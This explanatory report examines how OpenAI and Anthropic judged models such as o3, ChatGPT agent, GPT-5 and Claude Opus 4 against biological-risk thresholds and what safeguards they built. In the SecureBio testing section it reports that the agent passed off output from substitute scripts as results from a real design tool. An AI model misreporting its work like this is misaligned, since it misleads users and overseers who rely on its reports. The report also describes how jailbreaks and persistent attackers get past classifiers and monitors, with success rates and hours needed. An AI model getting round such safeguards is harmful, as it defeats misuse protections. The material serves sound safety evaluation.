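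The stronger evidence came from eight members of SecureBio's AI group, who spent hours testing a helpful-only version of the model through the ChatGPT interface. They concluded that it performed at roughly the level of o3, except that it did better on tasks where finding and analyzing many sources helped. They thought this gave it some qualitatively new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

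The most quotable result behind that judgment comes from World-Class Biology, a very difficult SecureBio benchmark. SecureBio picked ten questions that depended mainly on a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, whereas o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. If the agent had only o3's average 15% chance on each question, it would get four or more right about one time in twenty, so luck is an unlikely but not negligible explanation.

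The choice of questions also favored the agent. SecureBio selected them partly because o3 failed on them, so a model with the same overall ability but different weaknesses would tend to beat o3 on this set. In SecureBio's later results, o3 scored 44% on World-Class Biology, which shows how untypical the ten questions were. They are decent evidence that the agent was better at hard literature searches, but they can't show how much better it was at biology in general.

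SecureBio's other results were mixed:

- On the VCT, the agent answered the ten control questions, which o3 reliably gets right, and failed the 15 hard ones. Its pattern was the same as o3's.
- On two unpublished tests, about human pathogens and molecular biology, the agent scored below o3. OpenAI's product had apparently changed during the testing, and the agent began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of a long series of searches. These scores probably understate what it could do.
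- On a DNA design task, the agent was perfect in nearly every run.
- On a task about acquiring a pathogen, it was partly successful and avoided an error that usually stopped earlier models.
- On a task that required specialist design software, it couldn't install or run the program. It wrote substitute scripts and misrepresented their output as results from the real tool, which o3 had also done after similar failures.

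That last failure matters for judging the danger because a novice who can't tell a real result from an invented one could waste a lot of time on it, while an expert would be more likely to notice. But SecureBio's virologists found that the agent gave more accurate citations and links than earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach. This would help users check its answers, but only if they could understand the papers.

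### What seven experts found

OpenAI invited seven more experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They tried their own tasks and filled in a survey about how well the model did and whom it would help. On average, they rated its success at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10.

The experts rated the agent about as highly as a subject-matter expert at retrieving protocols, troubleshooting experiments and answering specialist questions. It did worse when it had to act, such as by operating biological design tools. OpenAI suggested that incomplete responses and technical glitches may have been responsible. If so, part of the weakness came from the product being unreliable, and a software update could fix it.

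The experts thought the agent could compress days of research into minutes. They expected it to most help graduate students and researchers moving in from other fields, who already had laboratory experience and judgment. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills and the ability to evaluate its advice. The agent still gave incorrect details that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars.

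OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices with a basic relevant background, but the experts saw the clearest uplift among people a step or two above them. They still said the real threat was a resourceful novice who was willing to persist. Such a person could survive several expensive mistakes, and OpenAI's threat model already assumes weeks or months of effort.

The survey's main limitation is that the experts were predicting how the model would affect other people. Someone with years of laboratory training may find it hard to judge which mistakes a beginner would catch. The average rating also deserves little weight because it comes from only seven people, and OpenAI asked for their opinions without running a controlled comparison.

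### The cumulative-steps argument

OpenAI reasoned that its previous models were already on the cusp of High and that ChatGPT agent was an incremental improvement on them. It did not base its decision on any single result. Each recent gain might look minor in isolation, it wrote, but "collectively, we believe that steps like these can move the model across" the threshold.

The reasoning guards against the "frog-boiling effect" that Anthropic warned about, and it fits OpenAI's use of a fixed 2021 baseline.

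But the argument cannot show which model crosses the threshold, and it gives no reason to think the crossing happened between April and July 2025.

Both premises were already true of o3. OpenAI had said in February that its models were on the cusp of High capability, and o3 then beat deep research's best ProtocolQA score by up to 15 points, before the correction for contamination. If OpenAI had applied the argument consistently, it would have treated o3 as High in April. Whether o3 had already crossed that threshold was later disputed.

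The table shows how little the published scores separate the models on either side of the decision.

| Release | Virology questions | ProtocolQA (median expert 42%) | Tacit knowledge (baselines 63% and 80%) | OpenAI's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep research | 62%; human average 40% | 28% | 72% | Medium |
| o3 | Above 40% | 43%, later revised to below 42% | Between the baselines | Below High |
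| ChatGPT agent | Above 40%; no gain over earlier models | Best so far, but below 42% | Between the baselines | Treated as High |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | Above the expert baseline of 22.1% under harder scoring | Below ChatGPT agent | Between the baselines, below o3 | Treated as High |

On these tests, the label changed much more than the scores did. The best argument for a real difference in July is the agent's skill at searching and combining sources, which OpenAI's standard tests barely measure. But deep research had offered multi-step searches since February, and the published World-Class Biology figures compare the agent only with o3, so they don't show how much the agent added to what deep research could already do.

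OpenAI's framework and safeguards had changed as well as the model. The older framework would have barred the release of a model that still rated High after safety measures. Version 2 allows the release of a High model with sufficient safeguards, and by July OpenAI had finished a set that it considered sufficient. Declaring High had therefore become much less of an obstacle to release. This doesn't make the decision wrong, since a precaution is easier to justify when it has fewer drawbacks, but it helps explain why OpenAI declared High in July on evidence not very different from April's.

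### GPT-5: High for the sake of readiness

OpenAI was more candid about this three weeks later, in its *GPT-5 System Card* (7 August 2025). The company again wrote that it lacked definitive evidence of High capability. It said the model "remains on the cusp" and that the company was applying the label "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates". Anthropic had given a very similar reason for deciding on ASL-3 in advance.

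In July, OpenAI had argued that accumulated gains might already have put ChatGPT agent past the threshold. It justified the safeguards for GPT-5 differently, saying that the model was still below the threshold and that it was preparing for the next one. Both justifications lead to the same safeguards.

SecureBio's tests support the description of GPT-5 as no great advance in dangerous biology. Its averages over ten runs put the new model level with o3:

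| SecureBio test | GPT-5, reasoning version | o3 | Human experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | Not given |

The experts answered questions chosen to suit their own specialties, which if anything gave them an advantage, but both models still beat them comfortably. One could argue that o3 was dangerous too, if expert-level answers are enough to help a novice, or that neither model was, if hands-on skill is the main barrier.

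On longer tasks, helpful-only versions of GPT-5 and o3 again performed similarly. GPT-5 was slightly weaker on two tasks, slightly stronger on one and nearly identical on another. In automating a common DNA assembly procedure on a laboratory robot, GPT-5 scored 0.15, compared with 0.22 for both o3 and the human baseline. The models were much less impressive at getting a machine to carry out the work than at answering questions about it.

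In the same results, helpful-only models, which have had their refusal training removed, scored lower on the test about human pathogens. GPT-5 fell from 53.7% to 42.9% and o3 from 58.3% to 46.0%. The extra training that makes a model compliant may damage its other abilities, which is a reason to believe OpenAI when it calls its results a lower bound.

OpenAI also changed its tests in August. SecureBio had made the virology questions harder by requiring the model to select every correct answer instead of just one. The expert baseline fell from 40% to 22.1%, so the August scores cannot be compared directly with those from earlier in the year.

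OpenAI also introduced TroubleshootingBench, a test of unpublished, practical knowledge that addresses the contamination problem in ProtocolQA. Scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 procedures they had used in the lab, changing several steps of any that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions about realistic mistakes for each procedure. GPT-5 scored highest, but it beat o3 by only one percentage point, even though OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High and had placed o3 below that level.

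### How OpenAI has classified later models

The High label became routine in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, treats all three models in the family as High in biology and chemistry, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI gave the same classification to the new versions of Sol and Luna it released in August.

OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. By then the company was publishing an "indicative threshold" for each test of High capability. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two scores for each test because the model refused many of the questions. The higher score counts every refusal as a correct answer, so it is an upper bound.

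| Test | Indicative threshold | Score | Score counting refusals as correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counted three of the four as above the threshold and concluded that it should treat Astra as High as a precaution. The tacit knowledge result is the least certain, because it passes only after the adjustment. The test has 60 questions, so the scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. If Astra had answered the refused questions as accurately as the others, it would have scored about 86%, which is above the threshold. But it may have refused the hardest questions, in which case the true figure would be lower. OpenAI is considering retiring this test and TroubleshootingBench because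 both may be saturated.

Scores on ProtocolQA have barely changed. Astra's upper bound of 45.4% is a few points above the median expert from 2025, although the model is far more capable in general than o3 was. Troubleshooting published procedures may still be difficult for models, or the test may have a low ceiling, given that even the experts' consensus scored only 54%. OpenAI now describes that 54% as the score of an 80th-percentile expert, whereas in 2025 it called it the consensus. These are different measures, so the description affects how demanding the 54% baseline appears.

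OpenAI's choice of baseline also matters for the tacit knowledge test, where its threshold is the consensus score of 80%. On the other three tests, it uses what it describes as 80th-percentile performance. An 80th-percentile expert scored 63% on tacit knowledge, and deep research had passed that mark in February 2025. If OpenAI had used the 80th-percentile baseline here too, this test would have counted toward High from the start.

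OpenAI wrote that further laboratory studies of uplift "may ultimately change this conclusion". So 14 months after ChatGPT agent, the company still regarded the High classification as a precaution it might withdraw. The same month, Anthropic said that its strongest released model had reached the comparable threshold.

OpenAI was more confident that Astra fell below Critical, the level above High. It used four tests of biological prediction, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. Astra came closest when predicting how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. The thresholds are preliminary, and OpenAI said that three of them were difficult to set.

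OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI again classified both models as High in biology and chemistry. SecureBio tested Astra before the launch, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable, with mixed changes from earlier models but no "distinct step change in biological capabilities".

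## The case that the safeguards were ready in time

Anthropic and OpenAI both defended their decisions by saying they had built stronger safeguards "before we needed them", in Anthropic's words, so the first model that might have needed them had them at release. OpenAI said its safeguards for ChatGPT agent drew on more than a year of work. Fortune (2025) reported that Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such protections.

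A company that waits for proof of danger may leave a dangerous model on the market while it builds protections. Acting too early is a much less serious mistake, because the company refuses some harmless questions and pays for extra computing but can switch the protections off later. A careful developer should therefore expect some of its precautions to turn out unnecessary.

Acting early seems to have had fairly small drawbacks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a practical version of Anthropic's main new safeguard. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a version that refused only 0.05% of queries and needed a small fraction of the computing.

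Anthropic also had a business reason to prepare, since its own policy would have required it to hold back a model whose safeguards were unfinished. "We really don't want to impact customers," Jared Kaplan told TIME shortly before the launch.

Some biosecurity specialists welcomed the approach. Teran, who advises the biosecurity program at NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for declaring High capability without definitive evidence (*ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*). But Teran added that the real test would be how well the system resisted jailbreaks in practice and how quickly OpenAI caught malicious users.

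### How Anthropic's safeguards work

Claude Opus 4 had the same kind of refusal training as earlier Claude models. The main addition was a pair of classifiers, which Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. One checks what the user writes, and the other checks the model's answer as it is generated.

Anthropic trains the guards on artificial examples, so it doesn't have to wait for real attacks. The process, described by Sharma and colleagues, starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and prohibited subjects. Their constitution for chemical weapons permits high-school chemistry but prohibits help with purifying restricted chemicals. For Opus 4, Anthropic sorted uses into those it prohibits, those it clearly permits, and a middle group that could be legitimate but could also help a weapons project.

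A helpful-only model then writes questions in each category and answers them. Anthropic uses language models to remove accidental refusals, translate and paraphrase the examples, and disguise them with known jailbreak techniques. It also has a model generate new attacks. It trains the classifiers on all these examples and on harmless text, so that they learn what not to block. If a new threat appears, the company can rewrite the constitution and generate new examples.

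The output guard's task is harder because users see an answer while the model is still producing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the guard uses the text so far to estimate the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer once the estimate passes a set limit. Training penalizes wrong estimates at every token, which rewards the guard for recognizing a dangerous answer early. Later in training, the score at each token becomes the highest estimate so far. This matches actual use, where a single estimate over the limit ends the answer.

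No guard catches everything. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes five further measures, most of them for finding and repairing failures:

- Offline monitoring examines conversations afterward with more powerful classifiers. They can be slower and more thorough than the live guards, but they can't stop an answer that a user has already seen.
- A bug bounty pays $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. A tester who needs 50 hours to find a top-quality one would earn $520 an hour. By launch the program had turned up one, which Anthropic patched after paying the finder $25,000, according to TIME.
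- Threat intelligence firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked access keys.
- Rapid response adjusts the guards when someone finds a jailbreak, often within one to ten days. An attack that exposes a deeper weakness could take weeks or months to fix.
- Vetted exemptions let some organizations use the model without certain blocks. Anthropic checks that they are legitimate, secure and have followed its rules, then keeps monitoring them.

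Anthropic tested its repair method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks on its guards. It split them by date, had a language model write variations on the older half, and trained a new guard on those variations. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new guard took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it another hour or two, although deployment could take days. False alarms on one set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

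This is good evidence that Anthropic can quickly fix vulnerabilities to a familiar kind of attack. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic can do the same for unfamiliar kinds, because the newer attacks came from the same testing program as the older ones. Anthropic also found that the method helped less against attacks unlike those in the training data.

### Anthropic's evidence that the guards work

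In the earliest large test, which used a prototype safeguard, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to find one strategy that would get answers to ten dangerous questions, offering up to $15,000. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports described a strategy that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave.

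That prototype was too strict to release, since it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The researchers then built the practical version, which blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test on chemical weapons, compared with 14% for a model that had only refusal training. They did not test that version in the same contest with human attackers.

Anthropic next opened a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the safeguards on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Anthropic estimated that these four spent an average of 50 hours each, with a minimum of 33. Even people who had solved seven questions needed at least three more hours of active work for the last one.

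The challenge also gave participants help that a real attacker would lack. An automatic grader told them whether an answer contained enough correct detail, and by the sixth question they had needed at least 40 rounds of feedback. Without it, a novice couldn't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. But someone who found a good jailbreak could share it, so others wouldn't have to spend 50 hours finding their own.

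Successful jailbreaks usually produced less detailed answers than an unguarded model gave. Across the eight questions, the passing answers earned about 69% of the points that the unguarded model's answers earned. On one question the jailbroken answers scored higher, 4.8 against 4.4, although Anthropic wrote that the unguarded model scored consistently much higher. The overall gap may also overstate how much detail jailbreaking loses, because contestants moved on as soon as an answer passed.

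Both contests used older guards and questions that differed from those a biological attacker would ask. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic therefore ran automated tests on the guards it planned to deploy:

| Test material | Share blocked |
| --- | --- |
| WMDP, a public set of stand-in questions about weapons knowledge | 64.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 72.3% |
| Anthropic's own trial on planning a biological attack | 100% |
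| 25 harmful biology questions disguised with known jailbreaks, 10,000 versions | 99.7% |
| Attacks that had succeeded in earlier bounty testing | 98.3% |

The two low figures are less alarming than they look. WMDP and the VCT leave out the most hazardous questions, so Anthropic did not want to block everything in them. The last row shows an improvement over an earlier system, which blocked 93.1% of the same attacks even though it had withstood thousands of hours of testing. But blocking known attacks is easier than stopping a person who changes tactics after each failure.

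### The trial with a working jailbreak

Anthropic also tested how much a jailbreak that gets through would help a novice. It recruited 24 people with STEM backgrounds but no experience in biology, and gave them up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring a virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a guarded model plus a tool that applied a jailbreak written by an expert. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans.

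The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the group with the jailbreak and the group with only the internet, which did about equally well. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak made the model much less helpful, but warned that other jailbreaks might not.

With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak. The contrast with the unguarded model is stronger evidence, because a difference that shows up in such small groups is probably large. The jailbreak group had three days instead of two, to make up for technical problems at the start. If those problems took up less than a day, the extra time favored that group, which makes its poor result more convincing.

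The trial covered a single jailbreak, and later measurements show that jailbreaks vary in how much they impair the model. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a hard multiple-choice science test while using two different jailbreaks against its safeguards. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with the first and to 49% with the second. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing with the first jailbreak and about half with the second. An attacker who found something like the second jailbreak would still have a useful assistant. The researchers expected that attackers could develop jailbreaks that impair the model less.

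### Whether the guards improved after launch

Anthropic argued that early deployment would let it learn and improve. Cunningham and colleagues compared four generations of safeguards by offering rewards to people who could break them. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight.

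| System | Attack queries | High-risk attacks | Universal jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output guards | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One guard that checks the question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| A cheap guard that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty program |
| Later version built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | None in about 1,700 hours |

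The system in the top row protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Before launching Opus 4, Anthropic ran its bounty on the same model with the safeguards it was preparing for ASL-3, so this row may be close to what Opus 4 had at release. If so, a skilled attacker needed about 27 hours instead of the 50 in the public challenge. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the attackers reported the 27 hours themselves.

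The newest system looks best, but it also faced the fewest queries. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up about one universal jailbreak, so there was roughly a one-in-three chance of finding none even if the newest system were no better. Expert testers outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks that it had missed in the system in the third row, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. The clearest gain was in efficiency. The newest guards needed about 3.5% of the computing that the oldest ones did, so Anthropic could run them on more models.

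### Why Anthropic considered this enough

Anthropic's policy required it to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic did not quantify this standard, because nobody can reliably estimate how likely an AI-assisted attack is. It interpreted the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely ways a model could help someone make a weapon and put significant obstacles in the way. It acknowledged that others could read the standard more strictly, as covering unlikely paths to a weapon too or requiring defenses that never fail, but it rejected those readings as out of proportion to the benefits.

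This interpretation is reasonable for a defense that will never be perfect. But it also makes the standard much easier to meet, and Anthropic both wrote the standard and judged its own compliance.

The company considered public jailbreaks the greatest danger. When it wrote the policy, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak for a leading AI model. With the new safeguards, it expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less". It based this estimate on how hard they were to find, how soon it expected to notice them, and how quickly it could respond.

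The estimate depends heavily on how quickly Anthropic notices and fixes each jailbreak. If this takes one day, Anthropic can stay within its limit even if a new jailbreak appears every five to ten days. If it takes ten days, new jailbreaks can appear no more often than every 50 to 100 days.

Even at the stated limit, someone working for 90 days could have a jailbreak available on 9 to 18 of those days. Anthropic expected a novice to need dozens of answers, which they might get in one day. The estimate is reassuring only if the attacker can't ask everything at once, for example because the next question depends on how the last experiment failed. Anthropic thought this was likely, but admitted that someone might make a very useful plan in a short session and carry it out without further help.

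Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to show why long projects favor the defender. They assumed a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful tester, and only partial information otherwise. An attacker would then get detailed answers at all ten steps of a project about 0.6% of the time. The researchers called the model illustrative. It treats each step as independent. In practice, a jailbreak that works on one question often works on the next, and an attacker can usually try again.

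Anthropic judged several other routes unlikely: finding a private jailbreak, buying one, abusing a trusted customer's access, using stolen model weights, or piecing together an answer from innocent-looking questions. A private jailbreak would have to work for weeks without bounty hunters or other users discovering it. That argument is fair for a lone novice, who probably lacks the skill to find one, but less convincing for a small group that includes a good jailbreaker.

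Anthropic also listed weaknesses in its evidence. The guards it deployed were smaller than those in the large human tests and had to raise fewer false alarms, so they might be easier to beat. Attackers had little experience with such guards and would get better at beating them. Protection was weaker when a little help would be enough, or when someone pursued a kind of weapon Anthropic had not focused on. Kaplan similarly told TIME that the company was trying to "narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses, such as those that could start a pandemic.

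Anthropic promised to review the whole argument at least once a year. If it learned of a change that materially weakened the argument, its Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and act within 30 days.

### How OpenAI's safeguards work

OpenAI built its safeguards around a map of the steps from obtaining or modifying a known respiratory virus to using it as a weapon. It marked a step as critical if an attacker needed it and a model could help substantially. OpenAI also covered experts making known threats, although its High threshold concerns only novices.

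OpenAI used this work to divide biological requests into three groups. Weaponization requests have almost no legitimate use. Answers to high-risk dual-use requests would help someone modify, grow or deploy a biological agent that can reproduce itself, but these requests can also come from legitimate vaccine research. Low-risk requests are for general explanations. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse weaponization requests and to give no detailed, usable instructions on dual-use subjects.

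Two monitors then check all of the agent's traffic, including user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers. A fast topical classifier checks whether the material concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model decides which group it belongs to and whether the user may see it. Like Anthropic's later guards, this arrangement saves money by using the expensive model only on material the classifier flags.

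OpenAI's rules restrict more legitimate science than Anthropic's, so exceptions matter more. OpenAI's planned trusted access program would give vetted researchers detailed answers on dual-use subjects while still blocking help with weaponization.

Persistent attackers also risk losing their accounts. Software and human experts look for people trying to make biological threats, including those who return under new accounts, and OpenAI may report extreme cases to the police. OpenAI tested this process on two days of traffic from people it had hired to attack the system. The process flagged every active tester for human review, and staff banned them all. Someone who asks fewer and less obvious questions would be harder to catch.

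### How much might get past OpenAI's layers

OpenAI published separate results for each layer:

| Layer | Test material | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety training | Attacks by testers with relevant PhDs | 0.879 of responses safe |
| Safety training | Difficult prompts resembling real traffic | 0.969 of responses safe |
| Topical classifier | A sample representing ordinary traffic | Caught 0.960 of biology content |
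| Reasoning monitor | Jailbreaks that beat an earlier monitor, and borderline cases | Caught 0.838 of dangerous content |

Combining these rates gives a rough estimate of how often a dangerous answer gets past all three layers. On the hardest prompts, safety training fails 12.1% of the time. The monitors stop a dangerous answer only if the topical classifier flags it as biology and the reasoning monitor then flags it as dangerous, which happens about 80.4% of the time (0.960 × 0.838). If the failures are independent, dangerous answers get past all three layers on about 2.4% of these prompts (0.121 × (1 − 0.804)). For prompts that resemble real traffic, the figure is about 0.6%.

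These figures only illustrate how the layers combine. The failures probably aren't independent, since wording that gets past the model's training may also get past a monitor. If the monitors missed every answer that slipped past the training, the full 12.1% would get through. The test material also differs between layers. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases for the reasoning monitor, so its recall on ordinary attacks may well be higher. The monitors also check several points in a conversation, so they have more than one chance to catch a problem.

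The calculation also helps explain why OpenAI worried most about universal jailbreaks. At a 2.4% success rate, an attacker would need about 42 attempts for each answer, and more than 1,200 for 30 answers. That many suspicious requests would give OpenAI many chances to ban the account. With a jailbreak that works repeatedly, the attacker would need far fewer attempts, and OpenAI would have far fewer suspicious requests to notice.

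The monitors' mistakes also cause problems for honest users. In the test of the reasoning monitor, 64.7% of the material it flagged was dangerous, so about a third of its alarms were false. The share of false alarms in daily use will be different, because most people's questions are much easier to classify. OpenAI said it had accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous content.

### Why OpenAI considered this enough

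OpenAI admitted that people might discover new universal jailbreaks after release. It judged the risk small enough because finding them would be hard, users who tried might lose their accounts, and the company expected to learn of public jailbreaks and fix them. It ran its own bug bounty and watched social media for attacks. Outside testers had broken early versions, and OpenAI had patched the weaknesses they found by the time it launched.

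It also considered whether someone could assemble dangerous knowledge from many harmless-looking answers. It based its answer on a trial in which people without biology backgrounds took one-hour quizzes about making biological weapons. They took one quiz with search engines and other ordinary resources, and another with those resources plus the ChatGPT agent with its safeguards on. On one subject, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the other, it was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it.

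OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect, of at least 0.6 standard deviations, and found no sign of one. The results also suggest that any effect was smaller than that, but they don't rule out a modest benefit. And a one-hour quiz is weak evidence of what someone could piece together over months.

OpenAI also acknowledged some smaller gaps. Experts disagree about which dual-use information is dangerous, so the safeguards could miss some of it. Users might briefly see prohibited material in a summary of the model's reasoning before the monitors blocked the final answer. Trusted customers could misuse their access or fail to protect it. OpenAI considered these risks small, but gave no estimate comparable to Anthropic's one day in five to ten.

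Once OpenAI had these safeguards, it could quickly extend them to other models, starting with GPT-5. In 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High in biology, making it the first Instant model with that label and the safeguards that come with it.

### Protecting the model weights

As part of ASL-3, Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls against theft of the model weights. The controls cover six routes an attacker might take, such as infecting an employee's laptop, compromising a software supplier or entering an office.

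The most unusual control limits how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic published no figures, but at one megabyte per second, for example, a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days to copy. A thief would have to copy the weights slowly or use enough bandwidth to trigger an alarm. The limits were still preliminary at launch, and Anthropic expected them to make undetected theft very difficult only "over time".

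An employee who needs the weights must also use a physical security key, explain why they need access, and get a second person's approval. A thief who takes over one account would therefore still have to deceive or compromise someone else. The permission expires automatically. Company computers run only approved programs, and sensitive code changes need extra review.

At the time, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or closely related jobs, just above the 5% minimum its standard anticipated. Outside specialists had audited an early design of the controls, and Anthropic planned further audits and simulated attacks. The standard did not cover attacks by some insiders or by any government that targets the company specifically.

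OpenAI described its security for ChatGPT agent in two short paragraphs. It said it limits access, hardens its systems, controls outgoing data, watches for intrusions and has dedicated teams for outside and insider threats, but it gave no figures. Zach Stein-Perlman, who analyzes AI companies' safety claims, noted in the post *ChatGPT Agent* that OpenAI didn't say whether it had put the security controls for High capability in place. He also considered the standard so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have done so.

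## The case that the safeguards came late and promises were loosened

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and ChatGPT agent on 17 July. For the 92 days in between, paying ChatGPT users had o3, which did about as well as the agent on OpenAI's biological tests, but OpenAI did not classify o3 as High. If the agent needed the stronger safeguards, o3 probably did too, which would mean they came three months late.

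The criticism about timing applies less to Anthropic, which launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards already in place. The more serious criticism is that Anthropic rewrote its promises when it was due to meet them. It narrowed one eight days before the launch, and in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

### What o3 could already do

The most striking evidence about o3 comes from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Dozens of virologists with PhDs supplied the material for its 322 questions. Each presents a practical laboratory problem, often with an image. The questions require both textbook knowledge and knowledge that people usually pick up in the lab. To answer correctly, a person or model has to select every correct statement from a list and no others, so lucky guesses are rare.

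SecureBio gave each expert questions from their own specialties and let them use the internet. The experts averaged 22.1%, while o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts on the questions chosen for them. o3's average in SecureBio's later tests was slightly lower.

The low expert average doesn't mean that virologists usually get their own work wrong. The scoring gives no credit for a mostly correct answer, and in a real laboratory virologists could repeat the experiment or ask a colleague. But o3 was scored the same way, so strict scoring doesn't explain its lead.

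The test does not cover manual skill, access to materials or the months of planning a weapon would take, and it omits the most hazardous topics. Each question also gives the model a well-described problem, whereas a novice would first have to notice that something had gone wrong and describe it accurately. Whether high scores on such a test imply real danger is a separate dispute.

Still, expert-level troubleshooting is an obvious candidate for the "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in OpenAI's definition of High. OpenAI did not discuss in its o3 system card how the model compared with specialists in their own fields. It reported results only for the easier, single-answer version of the virology questions, and did not explain why beating the human average on that version fell short of meaningful assistance.

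The company did say o3 could help *experts* plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It considered that risk limited because experts already know a great deal, but thought the ability might be an early sign of what was coming.

### What protected o3 at launch

OpenAI released o3 with safeguards. It had filtered some dangerous material out of the training data and trained the model to refuse high-risk biological requests. On the long questions about making a biological weapon, the release version consistently refused every operational planning step. OpenAI had also added a separate model, called a reasoning monitor, that checked for biological and chemical risk and could block o3's answers.

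OpenAI tested the monitor on 309 unsafe conversations that red-teamers had flagged during about a thousand hours of testing. It simulated the blocking afterward, and the monitor would have missed four of the conversations, a recall of 98.7%.

The testers had not been trying to beat the monitor. OpenAI noted that its simulation did not cover attackers who change tactics after a block, and said it relied on human monitoring to deal with them. It gave no evidence of how well that worked. Much also depended on the monitor, since testers had produced an unsafe conversation about every three hours over the thousand hours of testing.

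| Safeguard | o3, April | ChatGPT agent, July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training to refuse dangerous biological requests | Yes | Yes |
| Live monitoring | A reasoning monitor that could block answers | A topical classifier, followed by a reasoning monitor |
| Monitor's recall | 98.7% of unsafe conversations from red-teaming | 96.0% for the classifier; 83.8% for the reasoning monitor on deliberately hard cases |
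| Action against persistent attackers | Human monitoring; better detection in development | Account bans, tested on hired attackers |
| Safeguards Report | Not required | Required |

The recall figures can't show which monitor was better, because OpenAI chose harder material in July. The last two rows show clearer differences. For o3, the framework also did not require the security controls that come with High capability.

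So the gap was real but smaller than the change of label suggests. A novice who asked o3 a plainly dangerous question would probably have been refused or blocked. OpenAI was less prepared for patient users who would try again after each block, and these are the people it worries about in its own threat model.

### OpenAI's best reply

OpenAI can argue that it acted before its rules required it to. It had warned twice that its models were close to High, and it released o3 with a blocking monitor although it had judged the model to be below that threshold. In a June 2025 statement on preparing for biological capabilities, it said that it expected upcoming models to reach High, and that waiting for a biological attack before deciding on adequate safeguards would be unacceptable. In July, it treated ChatGPT agent as High only as a precaution, so it did not admit that the agent had reached the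 threshold, let alone that o3 had.

It can also say that outscoring people on virology questions shouldn't be enough for High. If it were, OpenAI's GPT-4o would have reached the threshold in 2024, before reasoning models existed, because it also beat the human average on the single-answer version of the questions. That is a fair point, but the full VCT is much harder, and there o3 outperformed nearly all specialists in their own fields, which is a stronger result than beating an average.

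OpenAI's July argument about small gains adding up is the weak point, because it applies to o3 almost as well as to the agent. If the agent was over the threshold and only a small step beyond o3, then o3 was either over it too or just short of it. If o3 was over it, the safeguards were late. If o3 was just short, the two models posed nearly the same risk, and a precaution that made sense for the agent made almost as much sense for o3.

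Any threshold treats some similar models differently, and OpenAI could fairly say that it had to start somewhere. But when it published its assessment of deep research on 25 February, OpenAI itself described the model as being in the uncertain region near the threshold. It did not apply the High label to anything until 142 days later.

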